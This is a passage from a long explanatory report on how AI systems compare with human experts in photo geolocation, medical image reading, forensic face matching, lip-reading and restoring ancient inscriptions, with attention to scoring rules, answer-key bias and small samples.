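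S = 5000 · exp(−10d / 14,917)

The 14,917 km is the diagonal of the smallest latitude-longitude rectangle that contains the whole map. On this map, the score halves with every 1,034 km of error. The same error loses more points on a smaller map. For example, a guess 100 km out would earn about 2,570 points on a map with a diagonal of 1,500 km, instead of about 4,680. Scores from different maps are therefore not comparable.

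Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models, averaging 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 km off. The finalists, who are the human reference, scored 4,770. The model's average has a standard error of 128 points, so the 418-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the two tests disagree

No model was in both tests. Mao and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Opus 5, so Opus 4.8 may be worse than the finalists while the Mythos models may be better.

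The tests also define the human level differently. Anthropic's figure is the error of a typical Champion player in ordinary duels, while Berkeley's reference uses the better of two finalists' guesses in every round. If one finalist is 20 km out and the other 800 km, only the 20 km counts, and the other player's guess may count in the next round. A single finalist would have averaged less than 4,770 points, but Mao and colleagues recorded only the better guess, so the difference can't be calculated.

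Another difference is that Anthropic compared medians and Berkeley compared means. Opus 4.8's median score in the championship rounds was 4,923 points, which corresponds to an error of about 23 km. By Anthropic's measure, it would have been far ahead of the Champion players' 151 km. Its mean score was much lower because a few rounds went badly, and how badly they went doesn't affect the median. The median is a better measure of how much a model can usually infer from a scene, but the mean is a better guide to who would win a real match, where one guess on the wrong continent can lose a player the game.

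Opus 4.8 scored zero in two of the 42 rounds because it ran out of steps before answering. Across all 23 models, 46 per cent of championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that it did not know. The instructions explained the scoring rule, under which any guess earns points, so declining to guess was always a mistake.

Among the stronger models, Claude Fable 5 lost the most points to unanswered rounds. It scored zero in 18 of the 42 rounds, which brought its average down to 2,821 points. In the 24 rounds it answered, it averaged 4,937, above the finalists' reference. Those rounds may have been easier, but Fable 5 would have matched the reference over all 42 even with a lower average of about 4,550 in the other 18.

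Mao and colleagues also tested 13 of the models under other conditions. With 80 steps instead of 40, Opus 4.8 rose from 4,352 to 4,594 points and GPT-5.5 from 3,815 to 4,407. With 40 steps but no ability to move along the road, Opus 4.8 scored 4,646, its best result, and Gemini 3.5 Flash more than doubled its score, from 1,698 to 3,939. Most of these models seem to have lost more from the steps they spent moving than they gained from the cues it revealed.

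Opus 4.8 needed little of each scene. In the rounds without movement, it typically looked at about 31 per cent of the sphere around the camera and never tilted the view up or down. When the researchers blanked out the top or bottom half of every picture, it kept 98 per cent of its score on average.

Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points, 124 below the reference. This gap is about the size of the standard error in the main test, so it could easily be chance. Using the model's best result from several conditions inflates its score somewhat, but using the better of two guesses also inflates the finalists' score.

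### How much depends on the set-up

The prompts, tools and settings that researchers use to bring out what a model can do, called *elicitation*, can change the result more than the choice of model does. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2,851 points in Berkeley's championship rounds and failed to answer 17 of them. Mao and colleagues also tried it in a different program, where it only planned and a smaller model carried out the moves. There it scored 4,686 points on the benchmark's location task, and 4,737 when a third model summarised its progress. In *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, an online test with single street-level photographs, it scored 4,757. The scenes were not all the same, but that alone can hardly explain a difference of nearly 2,000 points. The 2,851 is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini 3 Flash can read a landscape.

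Neither test gave people and models equal conditions, which a fair comparison would also need. World Cup finalists had one minute per round and placed their guesses on an interactive map. The models had no such time limit but had to give coordinates without a map. In Anthropic's comparison, the players could look around and move, while the models saw a single frame.

A bigger problem with Anthropic's comparison is that the Flickr photographs were probably harder than the players' Street View scenes, at least for machines. Haas and colleagues trained a second system, PIGEOTTO, on more than 4 million photographs, mostly from Flickr. Its median errors were 333 and 383 km on two sets of Flickr photographs, compared with PIGEON's 44 km on Street View. Part of this gap arises because PIGEOTTO saw one picture instead of four, and because its test sets still included hopeless cases. But the Claude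 models show a similar gap. Opus 5's median error on Anthropic's filtered photographs was about eight times that of Opus 4.8 in the championship rounds, although Opus 5 is presumably the better model.

GeoGuessr players would probably do worse on Flickr photographs too, since much of what they know is about roads, signposts and the camera car. On the other hand, duels get harder from round to round, which increased the players' errors and also made PIGEON's error higher than on its 5,000 test locations. Anthropic's comparison seems more likely to understate the best models' lead over Champion players than to exaggerate it, but only a test on the same photographs could confirm this.

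### Memorised photographs and small samples

A model may do well because its training data included the test photographs and their locations. Flickr photographs have been public for years, so Anthropic also ran a test on images from after the models' training data ended, and the results were similar.

The World Cup finals were broadcast publicly, and models could have learned the answers from the broadcasts. Mao and colleagues therefore chose 80 more locations that had not featured in public competitions. If the models had remembered the broadcasts, they should have done better in the championship rounds, but 19 of the 23 did better on the new locations. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both sets. They may still have learned from other pictures of the same roads, but anyone who has played a lot of GeoGuessr shares that advantage.

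Small samples are a more serious problem. Opus 4.8's standard error of 128 points over 42 rounds implies a standard deviation of about 830 points per round. Reducing the standard error to 50 points would take about 275 rounds. Public leaderboards often use far fewer. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, which describes one such leaderboard, most models were tested on 100 images from one of its maps, and some of the more expensive models on as few as 20. Anthropic used 6,000 photographs, so its results measure the models precisely, but its comparison with people is imprecise.

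### Newer tests with private photographs

In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho tested models on 52 photographs never posted online, which ruled out memorised images (*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). Both work for Bellingcat, an investigative group that often has to work out where pictures were taken. Claude's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. The leading models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of where they were taken. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km, a share close to what Anthropic had found for its stronger models.

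The test had no human players, so it does not directly show whether the models beat them. But it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's low errors came mainly from memory.

Postma and Ramalho were less impressed by the models' precision. An investigator needs the exact spot, but GeoGuessr's scoring barely rewards precision at short distances. A guess 500 metres out earns 4,998 points and one 5 km out earns 4,983. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, on which an improvement from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time, and they concluded that people still have to check the answers.

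*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) describes a smaller test by fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), a Shanghai news site. They used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and ran every model once. ChatGPT, using GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km, compared with 259 km for Gemini 3 and 420 km for DeepSeek. ChatGPT placed six of the ten within 1 km, but with so few photographs its true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

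ChatGPT could also search the web, which GeoGuessr's rules do not allow. Given a photograph of the Chilean coast, it identified a pier and then found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. This skill is useful to an investigator, but it partly involves looking things up. The winner also depended on the measure, as it did in the comparison between Anthropic's and Berkeley's tests. The chatbot Doubao and GeoSeer, a commercial location tool, were less precise than ChatGPT on most photographs but scored more points in total because their results were more consistent.

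Search does not always help models locate photographs. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Where on Earth?* that it made GPT-4o 13.2 per cent less accurate at choosing the right country, although it helped models on average at finding a street. In the Berkeley test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in all 42 championship rounds when it could search, because it used up its steps searching.

None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer models.

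### Which human levels have models passed?

General models have clearly passed beginners and intermediate players. In *GeoAgent*, six volunteers and the models explored Street View scenes from the same collection through the same interface. The volunteers' median error was 996 km, compared with 5 km for Gemini 3 Flash, and they named the right city 7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the model. Every scene was within two miles of a city's listed coordinates, so recognising the city was enough for a nearly perfect guess. This makes the 5 km error look better than it is, but the volunteers had the same advantage.

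Every model in Anthropic's test also outperformed Gold players, with a median error less than a quarter of theirs. The choice of photographs can't easily explain a gap that wide.

The best evidence for Master and Champion players is still PIGEON's duels in 2023. General models came later, and o3's narrow win over Patterson in April 2025 suggested that they had reached about Master level. By September 2026, Mythos Preview's median error was a quarter of the typical Champion player's, on photographs that were probably harder. It has very likely passed Champion level, though no one has published a large set of games between it and Champion players.

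It remains disputed whether any model has passed the few players who compete in world finals. The best model that Talreja and colleagues tested named the right country 91.2 per cent of the time, within the 90.0 to 97.3 per cent range of Casapu and two other leading players. Opus 4.8 came close to the better of two finalists at placing the pin once it could no longer waste steps on moving, but the Mythos models have not played those rounds. To settle the question, finalists and models would have to locate the same few hundred new scenes, with the same views and time limit, and the organisers would have to record every player's score separately.

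## Have models passed specialists at reading medical images?

A program built to detect a single eye disease matched ophthalmologists in 2016, the year the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. By mid-2026 the best general models diagnosed hard cases almost as accurately as radiologists, but they still scored well below them when scoring penalized confident mistakes.

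### Diabetic retinopathy from 1996 to 2016

High blood sugar can damage the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, is the most common cause of blindness in adults of working age, and doctors look for it in photographs of the retina. Two numbers describe how well they do. The *detection rate* is the share of diseased eyes that a reader flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of healthy eyes that the reader flags as well. (Medical papers call the detection rate "sensitivity", which is not the same as d′.) A reader can raise the detection rate just by flagging more eyes of every kind, so neither number means much alone. If the noise follows a bell curve, together they give

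d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96.

Johnson (2018) collected published results for AI Impacts in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| System or readers | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
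| First automatic system, 1996 | 88.4% | 16.5% | 2.2 |
| 2007 system | 86.2% | 23.2% | 1.8 |
| 2013 system | 96.8% | 40.6% | 2.1 |
| 2016 system | 93.8% | 27.8% | 2.1 |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5% | 6.6% | 3.5 |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 5% | 2.6 |

Every system before Google's flagged far more healthy eyes than the ophthalmologists did, and d′ did not clearly improve over those 20 years. Most rows are based on different images, so they are hard to compare, but the 2013 system and the first 2016 one were tested on the same public set and performed almost equally. Then a Google team led by Varun Gulshan published a program with a far lower false positive rate than any of these and a slightly higher detection rate than the best of them.

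Johnson concludes that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, though the series covers 20 years. Counting from the 2007 system would give about ten years, but that system was no better than the 1996 one.

The table also overstates Google's lead, because some of the 14 ophthalmologists came from other studies and read different images. Google's program did about as well as the eight who read the same images, so it had reached the level of a typical ophthalmologist and may have been slightly better.

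### Eight commercial systems in London

By the 2020s, companies were selling such programs to health services. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies to a test, reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). Eight took part, and Google was among those that did not. The systems read 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, none of which the companies had used for training.

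Results varied widely across the eight systems. The table shows four of them, with the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result for disease serious enough for hospital referral.

| System | Detection rate | False positive rate | Ratio if positive | Ratio if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 2.5 | 0.03 |
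| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 1.4 | 0.04 |

NEC's system found the most disease, but a positive result from it barely changed the odds. A negative result cut the odds of serious disease to about a twenty-fifth of what they had been. This suits the researchers' aim of removing clearly healthy eyes from the queue and leaving the rest to people. Depending on the system, people would still have had to grade between 23 and 74 per cent of visits.

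The systems look worse as replacements for people. England's screening programme expects its human graders to detect more than 85 per cent of referable disease and to clear more than 80 per cent of patients without it. Of the eight systems, only Remidio's met both standards. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because they were set to flag any retinopathy, and some of the patients counted as false positives had a mild form that needs no referral.

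Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems were at least as good as the programme's first graders at finding the more dangerous stages of the disease. The systems flagged between 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of moderate-to-severe cases, while first graders judged that 95.4 per cent needed referral. But the systems flagged any case in which they detected some retinopathy or could not assess the image. First graders noted some retinopathy in 99.4 per cent of the moderate-to-severe cases, and only three of the eight systems flagged more than that. Those three also flagged between 26 and 61 per cent of eyes with no retinopathy.

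Human graders and some of the systems missed more disease in older patients. Graders doing the first reading recognised 99.4 per cent of the most urgent cases as needing referral in patients under 30, but only 91.7 per cent in those aged 75 or over. Cataracts, which are common at that age, can hide the retina from the camera.

### What happens when experts write the answer key

The London study had no independent record of which eyes were diseased, so it used the graders' final decision as the correct answer. Most studies of diabetic retinopathy use the pooled opinion of several experts.

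Suppose three doctors each judge 90 per cent of eyes correctly, their errors are independent, and a test uses their majority verdict as the correct answer. The majority will be right 97.2 per cent of the time. A fourth doctor of the same skill would agree with it in 87.8 per cent of cases, and a machine that never made a mistake would agree in 97.2 per cent, so the test could show that the machine was better than an individual doctor.

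A test that uses a panel's diagnoses as the correct answers cannot show that a machine is better than the panel. A machine that diagnosed every image correctly would lose marks wherever the panel was wrong, and would score below one that copied the panel, mistakes included. As scores approach the panel's own accuracy, a higher score may reflect better imitation of the panel rather than better diagnosis.

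A larger panel doesn't remove mistakes that most doctors make, just as adding cues doesn't remove noise they all share. If most of the doctors missed the same faint bleeding, a model that detected it would be scored as wrong.

The London answer key had another weakness. More senior graders checked every case in which the first grader saw retinopathy, but only 10 per cent of those in which the first grader saw none. When a first grader missed the disease, "no retinopathy" usually became the official answer. The grader was then marked correct, and any system that spotted the disease was marked as giving a false positive. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the first graders, so some of the systems may be better than their scores suggest.

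A stronger answer key uses evidence that someone reading the image cannot see, so a model could outscore every radiologist and get credit for it. At the University of Zurich, researchers tested six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays and checked the answers against CT scans, which show the lungs in much more detail. *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*, a notice from the university's Department of Quantitative Biomedicine, reports that the most sensitive model found 27.3 per cent of the nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The models had no special training or tuned prompts. Even an excellent radiologist would miss some nodules that only CT reveals, so the figure alone does not show how far the models are behind people.

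### General models and Radiology's Last Exam

A retinopathy program looks for one disease in one kind of image, but a general model has to consider every disease an image might show. The Indian radiologist Suvrankar Datta and a team at Ashoka University built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to test models on this broader task.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested readers on 50 cases chosen from a collection of difficult ones from several institutions: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each reader had to give the single most specific diagnosis, earning one point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct one. The team kept the images private, and reverse image searches found no copies online.

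In the results from September 2025, four qualified radiologists averaged 83 per cent and four trainees averaged 45 per cent. The best of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1 per cent.

The choice of cases makes it hard for a model to outperform radiologists. Two radiologists picked only cases that had one clear diagnosis, that a doctor could diagnose from the image, and that were of a kind both had seen in the previous five years. This makes the answers trustworthy, but it excludes any case that a model could solve and experts could not.

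Google released its next model two months later, and the team gave it the same cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51 per cent in a single run on Google's website. It averaged 57 per cent over three runs through the programming interface, where it was set to reason at length. Those three runs scored 59, 52 and 60 per cent, so chance could account for much of the difference.

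One appendicitis case illustrates the improvement from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 failed to find the appendix on the scan, switched between two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease, and gave the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix and noted that it was swollen and full of fluid, with a bright wall and streaks in the surrounding fat. It then ruled out five other conditions that can look similar and answered appendicitis. Gemini 3 Pro combined these cues much as Casapu did with roads and signposts.

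The team concluded that a general model, Gemini 3 Pro, had passed radiology trainees for the first time, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model scored 51 per cent and the trainees 45, and with only 50 cases, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about seven points. The trainees' score is also in doubt. Datta and colleagues' breakdown by type of image gives them 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays, which average 56 per cent when weighted by the number of cases. If 56 is right, Gemini 3 Pro had only roughly matched the trainees. Either way, its score was nearly double GPT-5's from three months earlier and still far below the radiologists' 83 per cent.

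### When confident mistakes cost points

The first version of RadLE gave readers no reason to admit that they didn't know, because a guess could earn a point and a blank answer couldn't. For the second version, from 2026, the team tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Readers could now say "I don't know" for zero points or give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a correct answer at high confidence earned full points, and a wrong one lost as many.

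Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and almost matched the radiologists. When the scoring also accounted for confidence, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, about 23 per cent less.

The two measures can rank readers differently. Suppose one reader answers all 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right, while another answers only 60 of them, also with full confidence, and gets 50 right. The first is more accurate over all 100 cases. But if a right answer gains ten points and a wrong one loses ten, the first scores 200 and the second 400.

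A forecast of when AI will pass radiologists on RadLE therefore needs to specify which score counts. In mid-2026, the leading model on accuracy may have been only a few cases behind radiologists, but a different model led on the main index and was still more than 200 points behind them.

The index is often taken to measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but it does so only loosely. If a reader stakes s points on an answer that has a probability p of being right, the average gain is

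s · p − s · (1 − p) = s(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, and it grows with s. The best strategy is therefore to claim full confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and to say "I don't know" to the rest. A reader who is 60 per cent sure and honestly reports medium confidence will score less on average than one who pretends to be certain. Besides accuracy, the index mainly rewards knowing which of one's answers are probably wrong. This argument assumes that, at each confidence level, a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses. Datta described such a rule to ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, but at four points per case its maximum would be 800 instead of 2,000, so the published index must weight the answers differently.

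The gap could close without any model getting better at reading scans. According to the RadLE team, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Developers can train models to do this. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing cases to a person when it should, and The Decoder notes that Meta had recently almost halved the model's rate of invented answers by making it refuse more often. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.5 was more accurate than its predecessor but also more confident when it was wrong. Better accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration, and the second crossing may come soon after the first or long after it.

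### Other tests of general models

General models look better on RadLE 2.0 than on some other tests from the same year. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared such models with three radiologists with six to ten years of experience. The radiologists were more accurate than every model on a balanced set of chest X-ray questions.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a specialised radiology model, gives results on mock versions of the exams that British radiologists take to qualify. One part had 70 sheets, and no general model passed any of them. The developer attributes this to the general models' lack of radiology training, a conclusion that also helps to sell its product. It estimated the pass marks itself, and its own experts would have set them considerably lower. Counting only passes also hides any improvement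 that leaves a model below the pass mark. The report gives average scores for another part of the exam, where the general models were well below the mark.

Specialised systems are becoming less narrow. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, reports on a Chinese system in *Science* and calls it the world's first expert-level general-purpose imaging AI. "General-purpose" presumably means that it covers many diseases, not that it can also write code or locate photographs. Such systems may pass radiologists across most of their work before a general model does.

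### From test scores to patients

Hospitals want to know whether patients do better, but they can't learn that from a test score, partly because a system may perform worse on patients unlike those it learned from. Datta told ReachMD that systems trained in northern India often miss obvious fluid around the lungs in patients from the south. The systems also tend to miss findings that were rare in their training data, such as broken collarbones.

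Another reason is that doctors have to decide when to believe the system. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which better explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions, but more likely to accept its wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were better at resisting the wrong ones.

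In breast screening, a system's calibration could determine what it is allowed to do. Dutch researchers proposed that AI should read a mammogram alone only when its confidence is high, and that radiologists should read the rest. One of the researchers, Sarah Verboom, says in RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* that some women might eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their images, but "We're not there yet". Under this plan, a slightly less accurate system with reliable confidence estimates would be more useful than a more accurate one without them.

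Verboom wants a prospective trial to measure how much of radiologists' time the method would save. In such a trial, clinics act on the system's readings as new patients arrive, and researchers count the cancers detected, the healthy women called back and the cancers that appear before the next screening. A test on old images can estimate some of this, but it can't show how radiologists change their behaviour when they use the system.

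The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something other than reliance on AI may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, doctors' unaided performance would fall as they came to depend on AI, and a system could then pass them without improving.

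## What happened in face matching, lip-reading and the dating of inscriptions?

Face-matching algorithms improved from the level of students to that of forensic examiners between 2015 and 2017. In 2016, a neural network read lips better than a professional lip-reader. Specialist systems now restore and date ancient inscriptions more accurately than the historians who took the same tests. The strength of this evidence varies greatly, because the systems were compared with as many as 57 people, in the case of forensic examiners, and as few as one, in the case of lip-reading.

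### Four algorithms against forensic examiners

Forensic facial examiners compare photographs of faces for police and courts, and can spend days or weeks on one comparison. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested them alongside four algorithms and four other groups of people. The other groups were facial reviewers, who do similar work faster and less rigorously, for example to find leads in criminal cases; *super-recognisers*, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces without training; fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces; and students, who stood in for the general public.

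People and algorithms judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, of which 12 showed the same person and 8 showed different people. People answered on a scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the algorithms gave each pair a similarity score. The researchers chose hard pairs. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a set on which the leading algorithms of 2006 had always rated photographs of different people as more alike than photographs of the same person.

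In the table, d′ follows from the AUC if the noise follows a bell curve.

| Group or algorithm | People | Median AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 2017 algorithm | – | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| First 2017 algorithm | – | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 2016 algorithm | – | 0.76 | 1.0 |
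| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| 2015 algorithm | – | 0.68 | 0.7 |

The best algorithm did better than the typical examiner, but about 35 per cent of examiners scored higher than it did. Every group except the students included at least one person who made no errors, so no algorithm could have beaten those people on this test.

Even the lead over the typical examiner is uncertain. The test had 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, so the AUC is computed from 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The algorithm put about 4 of the 96 in the wrong order and the median examiner about 7, so a different score on a single pair could have closed the gap. The rise from student level is much too large to explain this way.

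The human range may also look wider than it is, because students took the test in one session, while the other groups had three months and could use their own software.

### What later tests of super-recognisers found

The super-recognisers' median was well below the examiners', but with only 13 super-recognisers the difference was not statistically significant. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same answers in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* and found that examiners most often chose +2 or −2, while super-recognisers favoured +3 and −3. Examiners also agreed with one another more, scoring 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.26 for super-recognisers.

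In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues used a 2018 proficiency test for forensic scientists, again with 20 pairs. The average AUC was 0.91 for 16 examiners, 0.88 for 37 super-recognisers and 0.88 for ten open-source neural networks, a statistical tie. The 106 novices averaged 0.76. Super-recognisers took 1.1 hours on average, compared with 8.7 for examiners, but unlike the examiners they sometimes declared with high confidence that two different people were the same person.

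The score of 0.88 is the average of ten networks, and a crossing depends on the best one, so this result does not show that machines are back below examiners. The highest scores came from 19 forensic laboratories, where teams of two to seven people agreed on an answer and averaged 0.97.

Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, picked 38 super-recognisers from 1,600 Australian police employees. The super-recognisers were more accurate than examiners when they had two seconds to look at a pair of faces, and equally accurate when they had thirty. A harder test asked them whether a face matched any in a line-up of look-alikes selected by face recognition software. They averaged only 65 per cent, and examiners did about as well. Police often have software search a database in this way before a person checks the candidates, so the person gets the cases in which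 different people look most alike.

The networks in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are probably better. A test of 20 pairs on which some people make no mistakes would be a poor measure of how much they have improved.

### One lip-reader and 200 clips

Some words look identical on the lips. *Towards MOOCs for Lipreading* (2022) gives the example of "mat", "bat" and "pat" in a sentence about what a cat sits on. The lip movements are about equally likely under each word (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a lip-reader has to choose from context.

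People used to be much better than machines at lip-reading. *Towards Estimating the Upper Bound of Visual-Speech Recognition* (2017) compared 24 people with an automatic system. People identified 52 per cent of individual speech sounds and the system 51 per cent, but people recognised 44 per cent of the words at the first attempt and the system only 20 per cent. People presumably did better on words because of their knowledge of the language. In an earlier comparison that the paper cites, six expert lip-readers recognised 21 per cent of words and a machine 14 per cent.

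A network can also learn context if it is trained on enough sentences. In *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild*, Chung, Senior and colleagues (2016) used about 100,000 sentences from BBC news and discussion programmes to train one, with the subtitles as the answers. They hired a professional lip-reader with about ten years' experience to read 200 random clips from the test set.

The *word error rate* is the number of words wrongly replaced, left out or added, divided by the number spoken. The network's rate was 50.2 per cent. The professional lip-reader's was 73.8 per cent on the clips he or she attempted, and 87.6 per cent when declined clips were included.

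The network's first version had an error rate of 76.5 per cent, slightly worse than the professional's. Starting its training on single words and moving gradually to longer phrases reduced the rate to 61.1 per cent, and two further refinements reduced it to 50.2 per cent. The network therefore overtook the professional between versions reported in a single paper, and an outsider who saw only the final result would have had no trend to extrapolate.

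The network could also combine lip movements with sound. When noise was as loud as the speech, it got 62.9 per cent of words wrong from sound alone and 42.0 per cent wrong from both, which was also better than its result from lip movements alone.

The main objection is that the professional lacked the usual context. The clips lasted at most ten seconds, and the researchers hid the background so that nobody could guess the words from it. A lip-reader would normally know the subject of the conversation and what the speaker had just said. *Visual Words for Automatic Lip-Reading* (2014) notes that people find lip-reading much easier when they know the subject, and participants who knew it recognised 53 per cent of words in a small experiment.

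The network also had no earlier sentences to go on, and it saw only the area around the mouth, while the professional saw the whole face. The professional knew which programme each clip came from, could study sample clips with their transcripts, and could replay each clip for up to ten times its length. But the network had learned how people talk on BBC news from far more examples than anyone could study for a test. About 91 per cent of the different words in the test set had appeared in the videos used to develop the network. A viewer who knows the phrases common on the news needs few lip movements to recognise them, and one of the sentences the network read perfectly introduced the latest figures from the Office for National Statistics.

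The network beat one professional on short clips like those it was trained on. Other professionals might have done better, although *Towards MOOCs for Lipreading* reports that even an expert can lip-read only about 40 per cent of a sentence. The network is ten years old, and machines can presumably do at least as well today. To show that machines have passed the best lip-readers, researchers would need to compare them with many professionals on whole conversations.

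### Restoring and dating inscriptions

Many Greek and Roman inscriptions have missing pieces. Historians work out the lost letters from grammar, standard formulas and *parallels*, which are other inscriptions with similar wording. They estimate a date from clues such as names, official titles and the shapes of letters.

Google DeepMind built Ithaca to restore missing text in Greek inscriptions. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) tested it by hiding one to ten characters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answer. Historians working alone restored 25 per cent of the gaps correctly, and Ithaca restored 62 per cent. When the historians could see Ithaca's 20 best suggestions, they got 72 per cent right.

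The "historians" were two graduate students with seven years of training. The paper ranks them above the average ancient historian but below established specialists. They could search Ithaca's training texts for parallels, but they averaged 50 restorations in two hours, less than two and a half minutes each. The paper cautions against reading the experiment as a direct contest between historians and machines.

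The students evidently did so well with Ithaca because they were much better at recognising a correct restoration than at thinking of one. Unaided, they found only a quarter of the answers. In the full test, Ithaca's 20 suggestions included the right answer 78 per cent of the time. If that also held for the students' gaps, they picked out the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where Ithaca suggested it.

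Ithaca's dates were off by 29 years on average, compared with 144 years for people. That gap means little, because the people could use only the personal names in each text.

Aeneas, DeepMind's system for Latin, was compared with a stronger human baseline. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a study of 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions, using 60 texts. Historians working alone missed the date by 31 years on average and Aeneas by 13, according to The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*. When Aeneas showed the historians parallel inscriptions, their error fell to 14 years. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that historians with Aeneas were better at restoring texts and identifying their province of origin than either was alone. The historians worked first without help and then with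 it, so part of their improvement may have come from seeing the texts a second time.

The dates used to score a system are historians' own estimates, so it could score well by copying their mistakes. Medical tests scored against a panel's answers have the same problem. Assael and colleagues checked for this with Athenian decrees that scholars had long dated before 446 BC because of how the letter sigma was carved. Recent work dates them about 27 years later on average. Ithaca, trained without these decrees, came within five years of the newer dates, so it had not simply copied the old rule.

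The text around some gaps gives almost no clues to what is missing. The writer Jason Colavito gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a first-century inscription from Germany. Aeneas identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words, but its guesses at names and numbers were far off. The rest of an epitaph gives few clues to the dead man's name, and neither a historian nor a machine can make up for that without outside records.

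Restoration has since improved. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on about 600 million words of Greek. For gaps of up to ten characters in inscriptions, its top 20 suggestions included the right answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Ithaca. Ithaca scored much lower than in its own test, probably in part because McGovern and colleagues removed any inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with the training collection. This guards against memorisation, but it also removes many standard formulas, which are the easiest passages to restore.

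Twenty specialists then compared the new model's restorations of real gaps with those of published editors, without knowing which was which. The paper reports that the model was at least as good as the editor in 77 per cent of cases on papyri, but this includes the 63 per cent of gaps where the two gave the same answer. Where they differed, the specialists preferred the editor 55 per cent of the time and the model 16 per cent, which is about 20 per cent and 6 per cent of all gaps. Editors therefore still seem to be ahead, though they had as long as they wanted, and the specialists were judging plausibility because nobody knows the original wording.

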